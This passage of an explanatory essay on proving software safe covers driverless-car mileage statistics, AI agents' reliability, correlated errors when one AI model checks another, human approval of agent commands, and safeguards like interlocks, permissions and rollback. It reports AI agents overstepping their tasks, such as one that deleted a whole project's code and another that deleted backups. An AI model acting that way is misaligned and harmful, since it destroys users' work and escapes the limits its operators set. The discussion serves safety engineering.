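*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same mathematics to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, their makers would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

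Even a fleet as safe as human drivers is unlikely to have a perfect record, and each death increases the number of miles required. With one death, meeting the same standard of proof takes about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a fleet as safe as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Driving that far would take the same small fleet 400 years.

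In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, the software researcher Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly". He questions the assumption of only 100 cars and calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years.

Recent mileage supports him on this point. In June 2026 Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo's driverless total had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June and was growing by about 50 million a quarter. Its mid-2025 pace had implied only about 240 million by November. At 4 million miles a week, driving 8.8 billion miles would still take about 42 years.

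The larger fleet does not solve Kalra and Paddock's problem of how to prove a car safe *before* selling it to the public. Most of Waymo's miles come from an operating taxi service, so the public shared the road with the cars while the evidence accumulated. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) accepts that nobody may be able to measure the safety of such cars accurately until very many are in use.

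Mileage is much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles works out to about 180 crashes in its record. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 15 per cent if conditions stay the same. The comparison of Waymo with human drivers is therefore far stronger for injuries than for deaths.

### Why an update weakens the record

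The calculation of 275 million miles assumes that the car's software stays the same, but developers change it every few weeks or months. At Waymo's current pace, a version used for two months covers about 35 million miles. If nobody dies, those miles alone support only the claim that the death rate is at most about 8.6 per 100 million miles, roughly eight times the human rate.

Miles driven before a software update can still count as evidence of safety, because an update usually leaves most of the program unchanged. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can worsen a program, so the earlier miles count only to the extent that engineers have good reason to believe the update introduced no new fault.

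Even a small doubt about an update's safety can add substantial risk. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that an update is harmless, but a harmful one would make the cars 100 times as deadly as human drivers. The 1 per cent doubt then adds as much expected risk as an average human driver poses, however good the cars' earlier record was. Engineers can reduce that risk by giving the update to a few cars first, so that fewer people are exposed before any harm is detected.

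Changes in use have a similar effect, as when Waymo's cars moved from city streets to freeways. In an exchange quoted by Jones, Lorenzo Strigini accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system and environment is normally false. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that lacks enough evidence under ideal conditions will have even less support in practice. That is a good reason to treat 275 million miles as necessary but not sufficient.

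### How the reliability of AI agents compares

Researchers usually measure AI agents by how much work they can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives agents the same tasks. It then estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level.

In May 2026, METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete at a given success rate. The estimate was at least 16 hours for 50 per cent success, but only about 3 hours for 80 per cent. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In June it published figures for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider them robust.

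An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time fails one task in five. If a job consists of five such tasks and all must succeed, the agent will finish it correctly only about a third of the time, assuming the failures are independent. A controller with the same success rate that set a valve once a second would set it wrongly more than 17,000 times a day.

An agent that succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person three hours fails, on average, once for every 15 hours of human work. The aviation target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, about 67 million times as long. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because most failed programming tasks hurt nobody. An agent can also complete its task and still do damage that the scoring misses, such as deleting a file the test doesn't check. Task success is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent causes harm, though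 it measures usefulness well.

To measure harm, testers would have to count harmful actions directly. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need to see no wrong deletions in 30,000 tasks to support a claim that these occur in fewer than one in 10,000. Developers can run many copies of an agent at once, so this is far more practical than testing an aircraft for 3 billion hours. But the tasks would have to be as varied as real work, because running the same 100 tasks 300 times each would mostly show how the agent behaves on those 100.

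### Evidence from outside the tests

The strongest reply to the pessimistic calculations is that they consider only test hours, while engineers also rely on other knowledge. A car maker has reviewed its design, tested its parts and built similar cars before. Strigini agrees that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence a company already has. But he argues that most of the final confidence then comes from that earlier confidence, which needs good evidence of its own.

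A record of successful projects provides less confidence than people expect. If a company's method has succeeded on all ten of its previous products, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of success. This also assumes that the new product and its use are similar to the old ones, as engineers assumed when they moved Ariane 4's guidance software to Ariane 5.

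An expert's opinion has a similar limit. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to treat such opinions conservatively. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a shutdown system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, the remaining 1 per cent is the chance that the system always fails, so the overall chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as about 1 in 100. To support a failure chance of one in a billion this way, the expert's doubt would have to be less than one in a billion.

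In a formal proof, an engineer describes the program and a desired property mathematically, then proves that the property holds for every input the description allows, rather than testing a sample. This can be excellent evidence against execution errors. Someone trying to prove that the Therac-25 always checked its turntable would have found that it skipped the check when its one-byte counter returned to zero.

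But a proof applies to a description of the machine, which can differ from the machine itself. If the description had treated the counter as an ordinary whole number with no upper limit, the same proof would have succeeded and the patient would still have received the overdose. A proof also assumes the task scope is right. In Jackson and Zave's terms, it can show that the requirements (R) follow from the specification (S) and the assumptions about the environment (E), but not that those assumptions are true. A correct proof that the Airbus at Warsaw kept reverse thrust off unless its wheels were turning would not have helped on a wet runway, where wheels can slide without turning.

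It may be impossible to write down exactly what engineers want to prove about a learned model. They can prove that a separate program limits a car's speed to 30 miles an hour, but they have no exact mathematical description of everything that looks like a pedestrian.

It is also hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They think evidence from a proof is best understood as raising the probability that a program has no faults at all, rather than showing that it fails at some low rate.

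Simulation can provide the enormous number of tests that the 3/*n* rule requires. Ten thousand simulated cars at 25 miles an hour would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers have made testing on this scale feasible, but note that the simulator, or the program that decides whether each result was correct, may itself be wrong. A simulator also contains only what its designers thought to include. If its pedestrians had crossed only at crosswalks, Uber's software could have driven any number of simulated miles without encountering someone crossing elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg was.

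A safety argument, also called a dependability case, combines these kinds of evidence. The developer states what the system must never do, lists the assumptions, and gives the tests, proofs and other reasons for believing the claim, so that an outsider can check them. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The makers of an infusion pump might therefore have to state that they have no evidence it works under water.

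A written task scope gives reviewers a better chance of noticing a false assumption than test results do. Reviewers can still miss the assumption, especially if everyone in the industry shares it. Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that adding a good development record to a long test raises confidence only modestly, and still falls far short of demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion.

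According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. The aviation standard DO-178B sets no figure for software errors and instead requires careful development and checking. Its defenders cite Littlewood and Strigini's argument to say that this is the only sensible course. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice is worth following but is not evidence of a particular failure rate, and that regulators should admit how much uncertainty remains.

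Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that a safety-critical program would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure can support a failure rate that low. A plant that needs a lower risk has to get the rest of its protection from equipment that does not depend on the program.

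## Safeguards that stop a fault from causing harm

Testing cannot rule out dangerous faults in a large program, so engineers also try to keep faults from harming people. An activated fault can produce a wrong output, which can create a hazard, which can injure someone. Each safeguard in the table either interrupts this sequence or limits the damage afterwards.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Example of what it stops | Example of what it misses |
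|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted conditions of use | Before activation | Clock drift in a Patriot that crews restart every eight hours | A fault that appears under permitted conditions |
| Input checks | Before activation | A shielding outline that crosses itself | An ordinary-looking number in the wrong unit |
| Separately written versions | Before the output | One programmer's slip | A mistake that most of the programmers make |
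| Independent interlock | Between output and hazard | An X-ray beam with no filter in its path | A danger that its sensor cannot detect |
| Human confirmation | Between output and hazard | A plainly odd action | A plausible action late in a long session |
| Least permission | Between output and hazard | A test agent deleting live data | Damage to files that the task needs |
| Safe state | Between hazard and injury | A beam that stays on too long | A fault in a machine that cannot stop safely |
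| Reversible actions | After the failure | A deleted file | A leaked password |
| Gradual release with rollback | Across all users | A frequent fault in an update | A rare fault, or one that a date triggers |

Researchers know more about how each safeguard works than about which prevents the most harm. Popchanovska and colleagues extracted the responses to AI incidents from 6,893 news articles and sorted them into 32 kinds. Their catalogue is a good guide to what companies and regulators do after an incident, but how often they use a response doesn't show whether it works.

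### Checking inputs and restricting use

A program can check an input by comparing it with fixed limits, other inputs or earlier values. Fixed limits are the easiest to write but miss the most errors. A hypothetical 25-unit limit on doses in the Omnipod insulin app would still have let through 20 units entered in place of 0.2. Comparing the dose entered with the one the app had just suggested would probably have caught the mistake.

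The program must also do something sensible after it rejects an input. Ariane 501's guidance units detected their overflow and then shut down, which destroyed the rocket. Leveson writes that many, perhaps most, of the errors in working software are in the routines that handle errors. These routines seldom run, so their faults can stay hidden for years. She recommends writing the routines first, because they then run the most during development.

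Operators can also keep a program away from conditions it handles badly, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off faster roads when there was a risk of flooding. They can do this before anyone has found the fault, but they have to know where the danger begins, which the US Army did not specify in its warning to Patriot crews. Users may work around a limit that gets in their way, as the hospital staff in Panama did with the limit on shielding blocks.

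### Independently written versions

Ariane's identical backup failed because it ran the same code. N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program vote on the result, works best when the versions make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read radar reflections, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out the faults the versions shared.

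Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each version's 241 results with those of another program, which had already run on several million test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times.

Even independent programs sometimes fail on the same input by chance. If P₀ is the probability that no version fails on an input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, then

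P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the versions' individual failure rates that, if failures were independent, two or more versions would have failed on about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. Three or more versions failed on 704 of these inputs, and eight failed on two of them. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

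Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot 180 degrees. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

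The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs. They claimed only that a system using the method may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that the programs fail independently, not that the method was useless. Some supporters of the method objected anyway, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what the experiment had done.

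Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents worked from the original specification, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller. Changing the model or the programming language often did not help.

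Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs could always outvote it. Voting did far less to prevent failures caused by the shared mistake. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, roughly as many as a typical faulty program running alone.

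### Checking one AI model with another

Developers often ask a second AI model to check the first, which helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

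Suppose, with partly invented figures, a model gets 100 of 1,000 such questions wrong. A second model that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently would get about 10 of those 100 wrong, and would give the same wrong answer as the first on about three. If the same questions are hard for both models, the second might get 50 of the 100 wrong. At the 60 per cent rate, it would give the same wrong answer on 30 of those 50, so ten times as many errors would pass the check as when the mistakes were independent.

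Adding more models does not necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but it was often outvoted. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar problem in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

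Disagreement between two models is a good reason to stop and check, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Where possible, the second check should use a different method. For example, a program can test whether a backup exists by restoring a file from it, which is much better evidence than a second model's prediction that it probably exists.

### Interlocks

An independent interlock has its own sensor and its own way of stopping the machine. The Therac-20's circuits, for example, blocked the fault that killed patients on the Therac-25. Interlocks work particularly well against execution errors because their designers need to define only the dangerous condition, not predict which mistake will cause it. Leveson wrote in 2017 that manufacturers still often replaced such devices with software, or kept the hardware and let software control it. If software controls the interlock, a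 single software fault can disable both the machine's normal controls and its protection.

An interlock gives much less protection against a scope error if its designers made the same wrong assumption as the software's designers. At Warsaw, a second interlock on separate hardware would still have blocked reverse thrust if it had also relied on turning wheels.

*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* recommends stating safety requirements in terms of the system's final effect on the world. For a radiotherapy machine, the requirement is that the patient does not receive an excessive dose, rather than that the program calculates the beam settings correctly. An interlock based on the dose requirement would measure the radiation itself and would need a sensor that works during an overdose, unlike those on the Therac-25.

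### Asking a person to confirm

People are poor at spotting a rare danger among many routine requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent. Once in each session, the study replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

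Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most such requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. But ordinary users approve 97 per cent of these requests. They reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, and they may give a whole plan more thought than one command in a long series.

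The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. People caught only six of the 116 it missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's, so people and the check probably tended to miss the same commands. Adding a human after the automatic check would therefore have helped less than one would expect from their separate success rates.

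People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that overreached.

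Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, written in plain language, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. Anthropic's testers saw many technical commands, one of which was dangerous. Both studies therefore support asking people rarely, about important actions, and in words they understand.

Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. Participants mostly set the rules to "ask me", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment did not establish why they approved so many.

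Operators also need a way to notice errors. Leveson considers it unrealistic to rely on operators to catch mistakes, especially when the machine gives them no means to do so. The Therac-25, for example, displayed a misleading dose.

### Narrow permissions and reversible actions

Permissions limit what an AI agent can damage even when both the model and the person supervising it are wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 50 of them, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the cases involved harm that nobody could fully reverse. People are more likely to report disasters than small mishaps, so these shares do not apply to agents' mistakes in general.

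Common restrictions were often unsuitable. Filters that block particular commands fail because other commands can have the same effect. A sandbox confines the agent to certain files but cannot protect those files, and it may block legitimate work so often that users turn it off.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary copy until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary copy, where a user could still reject them. The agents also completed 112 routine tasks about as successfully as before and interrupted the user less often. These results are promising, but they come from the system's own designers, and a hurried user may accept a bad set of changes as readily as a bad command.

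Backups provide similar protection only if the agent cannot delete them too, as one did at PocketOS. Backups also cannot undo a payment to a stranger or a leaked password. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers decide what agents may do, suggests considering how reversible each action is when deciding whether to permit it. An agent could then edit a draft freely but need approval to send it.

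### When stopping is dangerous

Many safeguards put the machine into a safe state, in which it should not hurt anyone. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, the wing-flap control system disconnected if its two programs disagreed, because the crew could still fly and land safely without it.

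A car's safe state depends on where it is. *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, because the traffic behind is moving much faster. The car should try to reach the hard shoulder or rejoin the traffic, but the fault that made it stop may also make it swerve. Cruise's car in San Francisco was pulling over when it dragged the woman beneath it.

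*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) bases the conditions in which a remotely driven vehicle may be used on what the vehicle can do to reach a safe state. The rule is sensible for other machines too. For example, a car that cannot safely leave a motorway lane after losing a sensor should not be driving on motorways yet.

Stopping can also endanger people far from the original fault. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) examined public records of stopped driverless cars and found that some had obstructed traffic or interfered with emergency services.

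On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. According to a company statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that replies were late and some cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block rescue crews after an earthquake.

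Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars quoted by Fortune (2025), called this an "operational management failure" and saw no apparent fault in the cars' software. That is fair if "software" means only the code in the cars, but the complete system included the remote workers, and its designers had apparently not allowed for requests from a whole city at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

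### Gradual release and rollback

A developer can release an update to a small share of users, watch for trouble, and restore the previous version if any appears. This limits the number of people exposed to a new fault, but it works best for faults that appear often. Waymo's school-bus fault led to about one citation for every 1.2 million miles, when the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. A two-week trial on 5 per cent of the cars would have covered 200,000 miles and had only about a 15 per cent chance of producing a citation. Engineers would have had a better chance of finding the fault by reviewing every encounter with a school bus, because they would not have had to wait for a complaint.

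Rollback requires a trustworthy earlier version. Airlines could return their A320s to the L103+ software because it had a long track record. If the update they removed had fixed another dangerous fault, going back would have restored that fault. Rollback also doesn't undo earlier damage, such as an agent's deletion of files.

### Reporting, recalls and liability

Whether a company repairs a fault also depends on who learns of it and who pays for the harm. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* reported that no American agency was responsible for investigating software failures in general, and that many companies withheld basic information about defects even when they issued repairs. Recall rules partly fill this gap for cars and medical devices, because the manufacturer has to tell a regulator, which can then question whether the repair works. Much other software has no equivalent. The European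 Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not negligence. A court may presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which could matter in a dispute like the one over Toyota's throttles. Manufacturers can also be liable for a defect that their own update introduces, or for failing to supply an update that safety requires, which makes it more expensive to leave a known fault unrepaired. The directive covers the loss of personal data but not of data used for professional purposes, so a company whose AI agent deletes its customer records would have to rely on its contracts or other law.
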